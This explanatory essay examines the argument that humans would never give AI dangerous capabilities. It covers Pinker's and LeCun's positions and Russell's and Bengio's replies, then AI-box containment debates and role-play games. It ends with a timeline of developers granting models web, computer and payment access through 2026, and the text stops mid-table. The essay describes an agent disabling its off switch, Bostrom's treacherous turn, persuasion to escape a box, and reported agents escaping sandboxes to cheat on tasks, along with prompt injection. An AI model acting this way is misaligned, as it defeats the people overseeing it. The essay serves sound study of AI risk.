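# The argument that humans would never be dumb enough to give AI dangerous capabilities

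## What is the "we would never be dumb enough" argument, and who has made it?

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. One of the oldest objections is that an AI system can do great harm only if somebody gives it the means, and that nobody able to build such a system would be foolish enough to do so. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the sharpest version of this argument in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He wrote that the disaster scenarios require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and yet "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it first. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made a closely related argument for a decade.

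The dispute now centres on language models, which are programs that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. A language model on its own only produces text, so if a user asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon, it can only write advice. A developer can change that by adding a second program that carries out commands in the model's text and feeds the results back. If those commands can open a web browser and fill in a card number, the system can buy the ticket. An AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps by taking actions itself is called an agent. Access means anything an AI system is allowed to reach or do outside its own text output, such as using a browser, a card number, credentials or weapons.

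Developers can limit an agent's access by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which its actions are supposed to have no outside effect. A sandbox is one form of containment, which means any measure meant to stop an AI system, a pathogen or a weapon from affecting the world except as the people in charge of it intend. Developers can also keep a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, on their own servers, where they can alter the model or switch it off. A developer who publishes the weights loses that control, because anyone can download and run an open-weights model and nobody can take the release back. A system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, regardless of how much access it has.

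### Pinker on access

Pinker's essay is a commentary on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and is mostly about society. He thinks prophets of technological doom overlook the norms, laws and institutions that govern how a society uses its machines. In one of the two AI scenarios he considers, a superintelligent system sets out to dominate its makers. Pinker answers that intelligence and the urge to dominate are different things, which evolution happened to bundle together in humans. He adds that such a system would need faster processors, the infrastructure to run them and robots to act through, which it could get only if its human victims worked to provide them. Until then it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He allows that one can imagine a malevolent and tamperproof Doomsday Computer with power over everything, and his advice is "Don't build one."

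In the other scenario, nobody intends any harm. Someone gives a system a goal, such as making paper clips or keeping the water behind a dam at a certain level, and the system pursues it at the expense of everything else. Pinker considers this absurd for two reasons. The designers would have to be geniuses who didn't test their system, and the AI would have to be clever enough to rewire brains yet unable to understand what its users meant. Only the first objection is about human conduct. The second could be right even if developers were reckless.

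Pinker appeals to the history of safety as well as common sense. At the start of the twentieth century, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers studied the accident statistics and changed rules and designs, and the death rates fell by more than 95 per cent from their peaks, often by 99. He thinks a society with that history will not suddenly give untested machines total control of the physical world.

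This record is probably the best evidence for the argument, but safety improved because engineers learned from a very large number of accidents, each small enough for society to survive and count. So the record supports confidence about technologies whose early failures are survivable, and whether AI is one of them is part of the dispute. Pinker is also ruling out an extreme case, in which people give AI total control all at once. Developers could hand over access in small steps that each look sensible, without ever doing what he calls idiotic.

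Pinker's essay also relied on the weakness of the AI of its day, and AI is no longer so weak. In 2019 he described systems that could do only tasks requiring no stepwise or abstract reasoning. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that early language models could not add one trophy to two, and notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker remains sceptical more broadly. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in September 2026, he stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paper-clip machine. Two months later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, he traced that scepticism to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

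### LeCun on safeguards

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. His version of the argument goes back at least to 2016. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with a thousand-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. LeCun put the whole post inside a mock tag that marked it as not really serious. Muehlhauser took the joke to cover only the second half, where LeCun proposed building a specialised AI to destroy any rogue one, but LeCun later repeated both halves in earnest.

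Yann LeCun made the argument in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. LeCun had posted an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, arguing that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with a toy example. He described a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent that picks actions step by step to collect as much reward as possible. In his example, the only reward, R, comes from fetching coffee. A human will switch the agent off with some small probability p, and the agent can press a button to switch off the human. If pressing the button carries no penalty, the agent expects R when it presses and (1 − p)R when it does not, so the optimal solution includes pressing it, even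 though nobody programmed in hatred or ambition. Zador objected that attacking people does carry a penalty, since they retaliate. Russell answered that he had only described the optimum of the problem as he defined it.

LeCun said he understood the mathematics but thought it irrelevant to any machine anyone would really build. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and "rather incompetent" to leave no way of adding new terms if it behaved badly in unforeseen ways. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he said, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" If the safeguards failed anyway, he said, people could attack the machine physically or build a second one to neutralise it.

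LeCun has continued to make this argument. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he told a press event in Paris that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". In Time's *Yann LeCun*, he compared switching on an untested superintelligence to flying a thousand people across the Atlantic in an untested jet. He told the journalist Billy Perrigo that building in a drive to dominate would be "really stupid" and that nobody would buy the result. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction.

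People often conflate Pinker's claim with LeCun's. Pinker claims that nobody would grant an AI dangerous access, while LeCun claims that nobody would leave the safeguards out of its objective, the goal or quantity that a system works to maximise. A system with sweeping access might be harmless because its objective is sound, and one with a terrible objective might be harmless because it has no access to anything. Each claim can therefore support the case for safety if the other is false, and disproving one does not disprove the other. An agent with a bank card is at most evidence against Pinker's claim. Evidence against LeCun's has to come from how systems behave.

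Some of that evidence comes from LeCun. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. This does not alarm him, because he thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that fine-tuning can keep them from giving dangerous answers and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). His position is consistent, but the models people use lack the built-in safeguards he wants, so his reassurance now depends on fine-tuning being good enough or on the models being too limited for it to matter.

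### The replies of Russell and Bengio

In the 2019 exchange another participant, Francesca Rossi, asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned to human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. He said the normal method in AI was to assume a fixed and known objective and build a machine to optimise it, and social media companies had done this with clicks. LeCun objected that Facebook had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because a capable company had still given the wrong objective to a platform that was not super-smart but reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun thought the story was unremarkable, because people correct bad side effects when they emerge.

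The Facebook case supports Russell because it counts against the idea that able engineers do not give powerful systems bad objectives. It also supports LeCun because it is fair evidence that engineers can replace those objectives later. LeCun said their remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity. He believed that existential threats have to be designed as such. Russell offered the fossil-fuel industry as a counterexample. Nobody invented the corporation to damage the climate, but by his account the oil companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and had outmanoeuvred everyone else.

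Bengio summarised the exchange for the others and then added a worry of his own. Suppose methods for keeping AI safe do exist. How could anyone guarantee that no single human will act stupidly, or more likely greedily, and release a dangerous system regardless? This raises the bar a good deal, because it is no longer enough for the typical developer to be careful. If a hundred groups could build such a system, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse would be 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent. (Real developers are not independent. A law might make them all refuse together, and competition might make them all give way.)

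Some years later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio examined the safeguards themselves. Engineers cannot write down everything that would be unacceptable, so they give a system a goal G and an approximate safety specification S. This works if the system can reach G while satisfying every interpretation of S. If G and S conflict, optimisation is likely to find interpretations that satisfy the letter of S but violate its spirit, much as a company's lawyers find loopholes in a statute. Engineers also design only how a system learns, not the behaviour that results. The comparison with cars therefore fails, because a car maker can check whether the brakes are there, whereas a developer can leave a gap in a model's safeguards without anybody having decided to.

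### What the argument has to assume

It is hard to tell how common the argument once was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in AI catastrophe, co-wrote *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, which describes sceptics of fifteen years earlier who expected any advanced AI to be kept in a physical and digital box, watched by trained gatekeepers. This is an opponent's recollection and gives no names, so Pinker's and LeCun's own words are the better guide. Many people also doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe without relying on humans to be sensible. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) dismissed the idea of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. A month later, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) wanted companies to withdraw their agents "just like a car with defective brakes".

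Neither Pinker nor LeCun set the argument out step by step, but it needs the six premises below. Restraint keeps people safe only if the first five all hold. The sixth is a backup, since a mistake matters less if somebody can undo it.

1. People can recognise the danger in advance. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, expected this, and quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's prediction that merely annoying machines will turn up long before belligerent ones. The opposite forecast appears in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025): people may recognise human-level AI only in retrospect, as they do recessions, with no buffer before agents are at work in high-stakes settings. The evidence to look for is whether early incidents made anyone change course.

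2. The people who recognise it are the ones who decide. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and wrote that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He could warn and he could leave. Chief executives are a harder case for the argument, because they do decide. The leaders now warning about AI gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, as Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, and they went on to build the systems anyway.

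3. All of them refuse. Here the conduct of the least careful developer counts for more than the average. LeCun's own account of Meta's Llama 2 model, in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, illustrates how few people it takes: the company's leaders debated every week whether to release it openly, LeCun argued for release, and Mark Zuckerberg settled the matter. Llama 2 did no catastrophic harm, but a more dangerous model could get out by the same route.

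4. The refusal lasts. A developer may rule out internet access one year and grant it the next, because rivals have done so or because customers have come to depend on the system. What developers connected their models to in 2021, compared with 2026, is the obvious test. Yudkowsky's summary in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* is that laboratories are now making "every effort to hook their AIs to the internet".

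5. Containment works when people try it. In September 2026 Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, said that agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, and had launched coordinated cyberattacks. LeCun put such incidents down to leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. He may well be right about the cause. But a leaky sandbox is a failure by people who were trying to contain something, so his explanation hurts this premise as much as the incidents do.

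6. People can reverse their mistakes. Facebook's change of objective is an example, and LeCun's off switch would be another. Open weights are the plainest exception, because a developer cannot repair a released model when somebody finds a new vulnerability in it, as Bengio notes. Nuclear weapons and laboratory pathogens offer a longer record of which accidents people managed to stop in time, and of how much of that was luck.

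## Can an AI be shut in and still be useful?

When Pinker wrote about a brain in a vat, writers had already been arguing since at least 1993 about whether people could confine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and still get anything out of it. Nobody had such a system, so they relied on thought experiments and a few role-playing games.

### Vinge's prisoner and Chalmers's simulated world

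The engineer Eric Drexler proposed surrounding superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, which gives the prisoner a year to think for every 32 seconds on the masters' clock. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

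Speed helps the prisoner less than it seems to, because his masters control the link. If they accept one message a week, he has about 19,000 years to polish it, but it is still one message, and he knows only what they have let in. Vinge's other argument is stronger. Suppose Drexler built the rules into the machine's mind instead, like Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous version even if a safe one were possible.

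*The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which the philosopher David Chalmers suggested evolving AI inside a virtual world that humans create and monitor. He thought this was the most plausible route to superintelligence and the safest, as long as there were "no red pills", his name (from *The Matrix*) for anything that lets an inhabitant out. By the next year he had decided that a leakproof world was "impossible, or at least pointless", because people have to observe the simulation to get any use from it, and what they observe affects what they do. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could behave in whatever way would get its observers to release it.

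Chalmers wanted to stop information leaking in as well as out. The keepers should not talk to the system or give it access to information about people, and they should remove any hint that somebody designed its world. Even then, he expected a superintelligence to escape if it wanted to. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when people might be able to study weaker systems without giving them control of anything. Developers break his rule against giving the system information about people as soon as they train a language model on human writing.

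### Alice and the dilemma

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares generalise the point in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*. They write that making an AI harmless is easy, because you can bury its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. But that AI will never cure cancer. Its owners wanted it in order to change the world, so they have to open some channel to it. They want it to produce something no human could, so they will often be unable to check what it sends out.

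Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, and people hope to get miraculous new technology through her. To help build something no human could have built alone, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares say the AI then has arms and legs, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" Pinker thought a superintelligence would stay helpless unless its human victims worked to equip it. Alice does that work willingly, because she is there to carry out the AI's ideas.

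Alice would carry out the AI's plans less reliably than the slogan suggests, though, because she can refuse a step, try the plan on a small scale first, or show it to a rival expert. For a harmful plan to succeed, it has to get past all of that, and the AI has to be both misaligned and good at hiding it. A useful channel still carries some risk, but how much depends on how much Alice can check.

One popular way to limit an AI's contact with the outside world is to build an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this proposal in 2012 and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* reproduce an older objection from Yudkowsky, that an oracle needs goals because it has to decide which information to gather and how to think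 about it. Bostrom's example of a narrow superhuman oracle, the pocket calculator, has no goals, so the objection applies only to systems that must work out their own approach to a problem.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covers the other ways of limiting what an AI can do, which the philosopher John Danaher summarised for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. Developers could limit the AI's output to "yes" or "no" on a teletype, and put the computer in a Faraday cage in case it learned to send radio signals by moving electrons around its processors. They could also stunt it with slow hardware or little data, but a badly stunted AI is just another piece of dumb software, and a mildly stunted one may overcome its handicap. Tripwires would shut the project down if the AI tried to breach its containment, gained abilities too fast or showed suspicious changes in its internal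 processing. Bostrom liked tripwires as a supplement to other methods, but worried that developers would grow impatient with alarms that kept stopping their work.

He also considered rewarding the AI for behaving. Suppose it values only secret strings of numbers, called reward tokens, and gets 99 per cent of all the value it can ever have from the first token, 99 per cent of the remainder from the second, and so on. If misbehaving carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries less than 1 per cent, then an AI that misbehaves can expect to lose about 1 per cent of nearly everything it cares about. A long-term plot could affect only the last 1 per cent, and the AI would get most of that by cooperating anyway. The arithmetic works, but Bostrom doubted that the AI would trust humans to keep rewarding it, and that humans could tell whether its work was any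 good, which is Alice's problem again.

Other readers thought this was too pessimistic. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who wanted more thought about pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That would probably work if somebody noticed in time and was willing to do it. A different problem, raised in the notes, is that a box only gains time, because a less careful developer may meanwhile build another AI without one.

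### The AI-box role-plays

People often take the Alice argument to mean that a clever AI could talk its gatekeeper into releasing it. Yudkowsky believes that too, and in 2002 he tried to demonstrate it on people who said it could never work on them. He played the AI and the sceptic played the gatekeeper in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. In the first game, in March, he offered Nathan Russell $10 if he held out. In the second, in July, he offered David McFadzean $20, but both men let him out.

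Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second game. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words doesn't count. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking. Some rules help the AI player. One gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI, and the AI player supplies the results of any test the gatekeeper runs, so the player can report that a supposed cancer cure works.

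Yudkowsky later played three more games for much higher stakes. By his own account in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, which left him with three wins out of five. Justin Corwin played 26 games, the largest set. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, both men got out in many of their games but not all. Corwin approached his gatekeepers himself and set no time limit, while Yudkowsky's had come to him. To find out whether an earlier win had been luck, a player known as Tuxedage accepted the two highest bidders as gatekeepers and lost to both. One of those games ran for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. Results are still mixed in more recent games, judging by the titles *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* and *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*.

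These games refute the claim that no amount of talk could persuade a person to open the box. They don't show how often trained guards would give in, because the players were volunteers and there were very few of them. Yudkowsky's rules also forbid both sides to reveal anything but the outcome, so that nobody can read the transcript and decide they would have resisted, but this also prevents anyone from checking whether the winning argument would work outside a game. The gatekeeper who lost the first high-stakes game said afterwards that he had intended not to care about the money, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Real guards would have such a motive, although a real AI could also offer them real cures. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

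The protocol also leaves out what happens to Alice. If the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanotechnology factory, which a real AI could use to escape, the AI player still hasn't won. Yudkowsky wanted to test the claim that an AI could take over a mind through a text terminal, so he excluded the easier route, in which the gatekeeper uses what the AI has made without ever deciding to release the AI.

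### Answers that people can check

Some answers are easy to check even when they were hard to find. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers to confirm a factorisation that took years of computing. A formal proof is also easy to check, because each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a simple program can verify it line by line. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that people can validate such a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned. They hope to extend the method to AI systems themselves and to the infrastructure around them.

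Yudkowsky has considered an extreme form of confinement in which people choose the theorems in advance, the AI writes proofs from the standard axioms of set theory, and a verifier outputs a single 0 or 1 before being destroyed with thermite. He conceded that this might be safe but called it useless, since learning that the Riemann hypothesis is provable wouldn't save the world. He said that researchers in his own field rarely know which theorem they need, and that letting the AI suggest theorems would again allow it to send people much more information.

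His verdict of "useless" is odd, because he was asking whether the machine could protect humanity from other AIs, and hardly any invention could. Mathematicians would have valued that single bit highly. The dilemma is therefore false in its absolute form, because a few outputs are both valuable and nearly safe.

A proof covers only what somebody has stated. A programmer can prove that a program never reads outside its own memory, but not that it is the program the customer needed. No theorem establishes that a drug is safe in humans. A clinical trial can check for this to some extent, but it is slow and could easily miss harm that appears ten years later. The only way to check a business plan may be to try it, and a user who wants a flight to Lisbon needs somebody to buy the ticket. Shutting an AI in and checking its output therefore suits mathematics well, software and science in part, and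 most office work hardly at all.

There are other cautious options besides formal proof. *Keep The Future Human* argues that people can get "huge utility" from passive oracles, narrow systems and general systems no more capable than humans. Drexler came to a similar view and gave translation as an example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. This seems right, and it weakens any claim that people must either seal an AI in a box or give it full freedom. But somebody has to check these systems, and *Superintelligence 15* notes that this burden may be too great for well-supervised systems to compete with more autonomous ones. Vinge had the same worry about his rule-bound machines.

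### Release one step at a time

Most patients can't check their doctor's reasoning, so they go by the doctor's training and record. It would be natural to treat AI the same way and give it more freedom as its record improves. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints a story from Bostrom's book about how that could end.

In the story, AI systems drive trains and cars, and later control military drones. There are accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic and a drone firing on civilians. Investigators trace these to errors of judgement, and smarter systems make fewer of them, so people conclude from good data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". The pessimists have been wrong every time. Then a group of researchers starts to build a general AI, tests it carefully in a sandbox and sees its behaviour improve as it becomes more intelligent.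 By this time whole industries and many scientific careers depend on the next advance, and when the researchers let the AI out, it turns on them.

A weak AI may behave well because bad behaviour would get it switched off, then stop behaving well once nobody can switch it off. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The AI need not have been scheming from the start. In his example, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy does good work for years, then becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal better.

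A record of good behaviour is evidence that a system is aligned only if a misaligned system would be likely to behave worse. Suppose engineers put the chance that a system is misaligned at one in ten. If a misaligned system would fail each independent test half the time, and a sound one would always pass, ten passes in a row cut that chance to about one in 9,000. But if a misaligned system can predict that good behaviour will get it released, and so passes every test, the chance is still one in ten after the tenth.

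Pinker objected that the doom scenarios depend on designers who don't test what they build. In Bostrom's scenario, the designers test their system thoroughly, and no single step they take looks idiotic. But his scenario depends on the system's behavior changing without warning. If systems misbehave clumsily before they can do it well, engineers will catch some of them misbehaving, and the safety record will no longer look clean. Bostrom also assumed that researchers would keep their system in a sandbox until they finished testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares now call the idea of a boxed AI "rather quaint", because laboratories use internet-connected computers even to train their models.

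## What access have developers given AI systems since 2021?

Bostrom's fictional researchers kept their AI in a sandbox until they had finished testing it. Real developers began connecting language models to the web in 2021, when the models were weak. By the end of 2026 they were selling agents that could read users' email, log in to websites and pay for things. Developers expanded access mostly in small steps, and several of the early safeguards did not last.

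### WebGPT and the argument about it

In December 2021, about a year before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI described a version of its GPT-3 language model that could search the web. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model used a text-only browser through a short list of commands. It could send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a link, scroll, go back, search within a page, quote a passage, or stop and answer. The program running the browser ignored anything else the model wrote. The model collected quotations so that human raters could check its answers without researching the questions themselves. The team trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better. Raters preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' own 56 per cent of the time.

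Nakano and colleagues thought GPT-3 was too weak to do damage with this much access. They added that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with the model's capability.

The project divided AI safety researchers. Its critics mostly agreed that GPT-3 with a browser was harmless, but they disliked where it led. The team had experimented with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, on the live internet, where actions can have permanent side effects and supervision is hard. The critics expected other developers to copy the idea with stronger models. (Facebook's researchers had in fact published a language model with search access about six months earlier, though theirs only wrote a query and received documents back.)

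The defenders replied that keeping models offline adds very little safety. They argued that a more capable model needs less access to do harm, so only severe restrictions would help, and those would make it much less useful. They would rather give a weaker model more access than build a more capable one and isolate it, because they thought most of the danger comes from capability and because developers can learn from a weak model's failures without much harm. The critics answered that if only severe restrictions help, a company worried about catastrophe should adopt them and accept a less useful model.

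In the five years after 2021, models became far more capable and developers also gave them more access. The defenders would have had the stronger argument if developers had accepted less of one in exchange for more of the other. One member of the WebGPT team did say that developers should think carefully before training models on tasks that require real side effects in the world.

### Plugins, code and open weights

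On 23 March 2023, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services through plugins. Its launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), likened them to "eyes and ears" for a language model. Expedia, Instacart, Slack and others built the first plugins, and OpenAI added two of its own, a web browser and a code interpreter that runs programs the model writes.

OpenAI put tight limits on both of its own plugins. The browser could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI wrote that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. A badly built website, for example, may delete a file or log somebody out in response to a GET request. The code interpreter ran in a sandbox with no internet connection, which OpenAI called "the right initial tradeoff". Third-party plugins could do more, but OpenAI described what they did as "safe, constrained actions" in response to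 a user's explicit request.

OpenAI had also hired a red team, outside experts who try to make a system misbehave before its release. They found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get round safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. The plugins could also carry out prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, so that it follows them instead of its user's. OpenAI used these findings to restrict risky behaviour and to justify releasing plugins to a few users first.

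Some of those experts were still uneasy. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen people who had tested GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. The chemist Andrew White had used it to suggest a new nerve agent. He then used it to find somewhere to make the agent, with plugins that supplied scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. OpenAI blocked such results before the public release. Dan Hendrycks, another tester, asked what would happen if a chatbot could post your private information online, "access your bank account or send the police to your house". OpenAI replied that it had tested plugins before launching them.

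In October 2026, only three and a half years after Hendrycks gave his alarming example, OpenAI began letting Americans on ChatGPT's free plan connect their financial accounts, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Hendrycks was imagining something a chatbot might do to people, whereas these users choose to connect their accounts and get advice about spending and investments.

In early July 2023, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's web browsing because the feature sometimes bypassed paywalls and privacy settings, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got 5 big upgrades*. Search Engine Journal (2023) reports that the company was working on a fix to protect publishers. Users soon asked for browsing back. This shows that a developer can withdraw access from a popular product, although the reason here was a dispute over content, not fear of what the model might do.

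In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. Open weights don't give a model access to anything by themselves, but they let each user decide what to connect it to. Someone running Llama 2 at home could write a browser for it without the limits OpenAI had placed on its own.

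### Control of a whole computer

A plugin works only with a service that somebody has adapted for it. In October 2024, Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, released a version of its Claude model that could use ordinary software. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that the model looks at a screenshot, counts how many pixels it has to move the cursor, clicks or types, and then looks at the next screenshot. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and for safety kept it off the internet during training. The skill carried over to other software faster than the company expected.

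When Anthropic first let developers use Claude to operate computers, it was not very good at it. On OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9 per cent, against 7.7 for the next-best model of its kind and 70 to 75 for people. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session it switched from a coding task to looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic told developers to start with low-risk tasks and built classifiers to detect when Claude was using a computer and whether harm was occurring. It also warned them about prompt injection, in which attackers put instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page it views through screenshots.

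OpenAI brought the same kind of access to ChatGPT on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests asking the agent to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". That requires a browser that can submit forms, so the main restriction of 2023 was gone. The agent also had a terminal, for typing commands to a computer, and connectors to private sources such as Google Drive. When a site required a login, the agent paused and asked the user to take over the browser. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, advised users to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

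Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes both OpenAI's assurance that "you're always in control" and its admission that the product introduced new risks. Both can be true if users pay attention, but that leaves users to manage much of the risk themselves.

Anthropic later let Claude Code, its programming agent, take over a user's computer. It blocked trading and investment apps by default and trained the model to avoid moving money or entering sensitive data, but it warned that these safeguards "are not absolute", according to Briefly's *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks*.

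Connecting a model to other companies' services also became much easier. OpenAI predicted in 2023 that open standards for this would emerge. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. A company that builds a connector using MCP can offer it to any compatible model. OpenAI also adopted MCP. Since September 2026, OpenAI has let a change in a connected app, such as a new message in a channel, start a task in ChatGPT even when the user is away.

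### OpenClaw, Muse and Dots

One of the first personal agents to catch on came from an individual programmer, Peter Steinberger. His OpenClaw is open-source software that people run themselves and talk to through their usual messaging app. In early 2026, when it was two months old, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called it the hottest project in AI. It had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A star is only a bookmark, so far fewer people may have been running OpenClaw, but those who did had to get through a fiddly installation. No company was in a position to release it in stages. Yudkowsky and Soares had complained in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that smaller actors hook new AIs up to "every imaginable tool" as soon as they can, and OpenClaw fits that description well.

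The large companies followed with agents that need no installation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Meta has a popular one called Muse and that the startup Instinct offers something similar.

OpenAI unveiled its own agents, Dots, on 29 September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the cool versions of what we all watched in movies" had inspired them, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A dot has its own computer in OpenAI's data centres and keeps working between conversations towards goals its user has set. Forlini explains that it can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects.

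At first, OpenAI offered Dots only to adults on its more expensive plans, left out most of Europe, and kept the feature off by default for large organisations. Nine weeks later, it opened Dots worldwide to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan and turned the feature on by default for those organisations. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promised that a dot would "find ways to help before you ask". In 2023, OpenAI had cited the user's explicit request as one of the things that made plugins safe. A dot still needs approval for some actions, such as requesting a refund, but it can now suggest them itself.

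In 2025, users had to take over the browser and log in themselves. From 2 December 2026, a ChatGPT dot could log in with saved passwords once the user approved a permission prompt, a request that an agent shows its user before an action. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says that with the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password. Xcelcor also reports OpenAI's warning that a malicious web page could still slip instructions past its defences, which only reduce the risk.

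Payments have the strictest controls so far. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), from 13 November, describes a system that hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele adds that some retailers ban AI agents from their sites, so a seller can refuse access even if the developer and the user have agreed to it. But OpenAI expects users to delegate more purchases over time.

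### From first demonstration to general release

The table shows how long OpenAI took to open each kind of access to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers after first demonstrating it. The rollout dates come from Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023) for browsing and plugins, and from Entireweb's *Code Interpreter Available For All ChatGPT Plus Users* (2023) for running code. These are the dates each rollout began, and a rollout could take a week or so.

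| Kind of access | First demonstration | General availability | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the web | December 2021 (WebGPT) | 12 May 2023 | 17 months |
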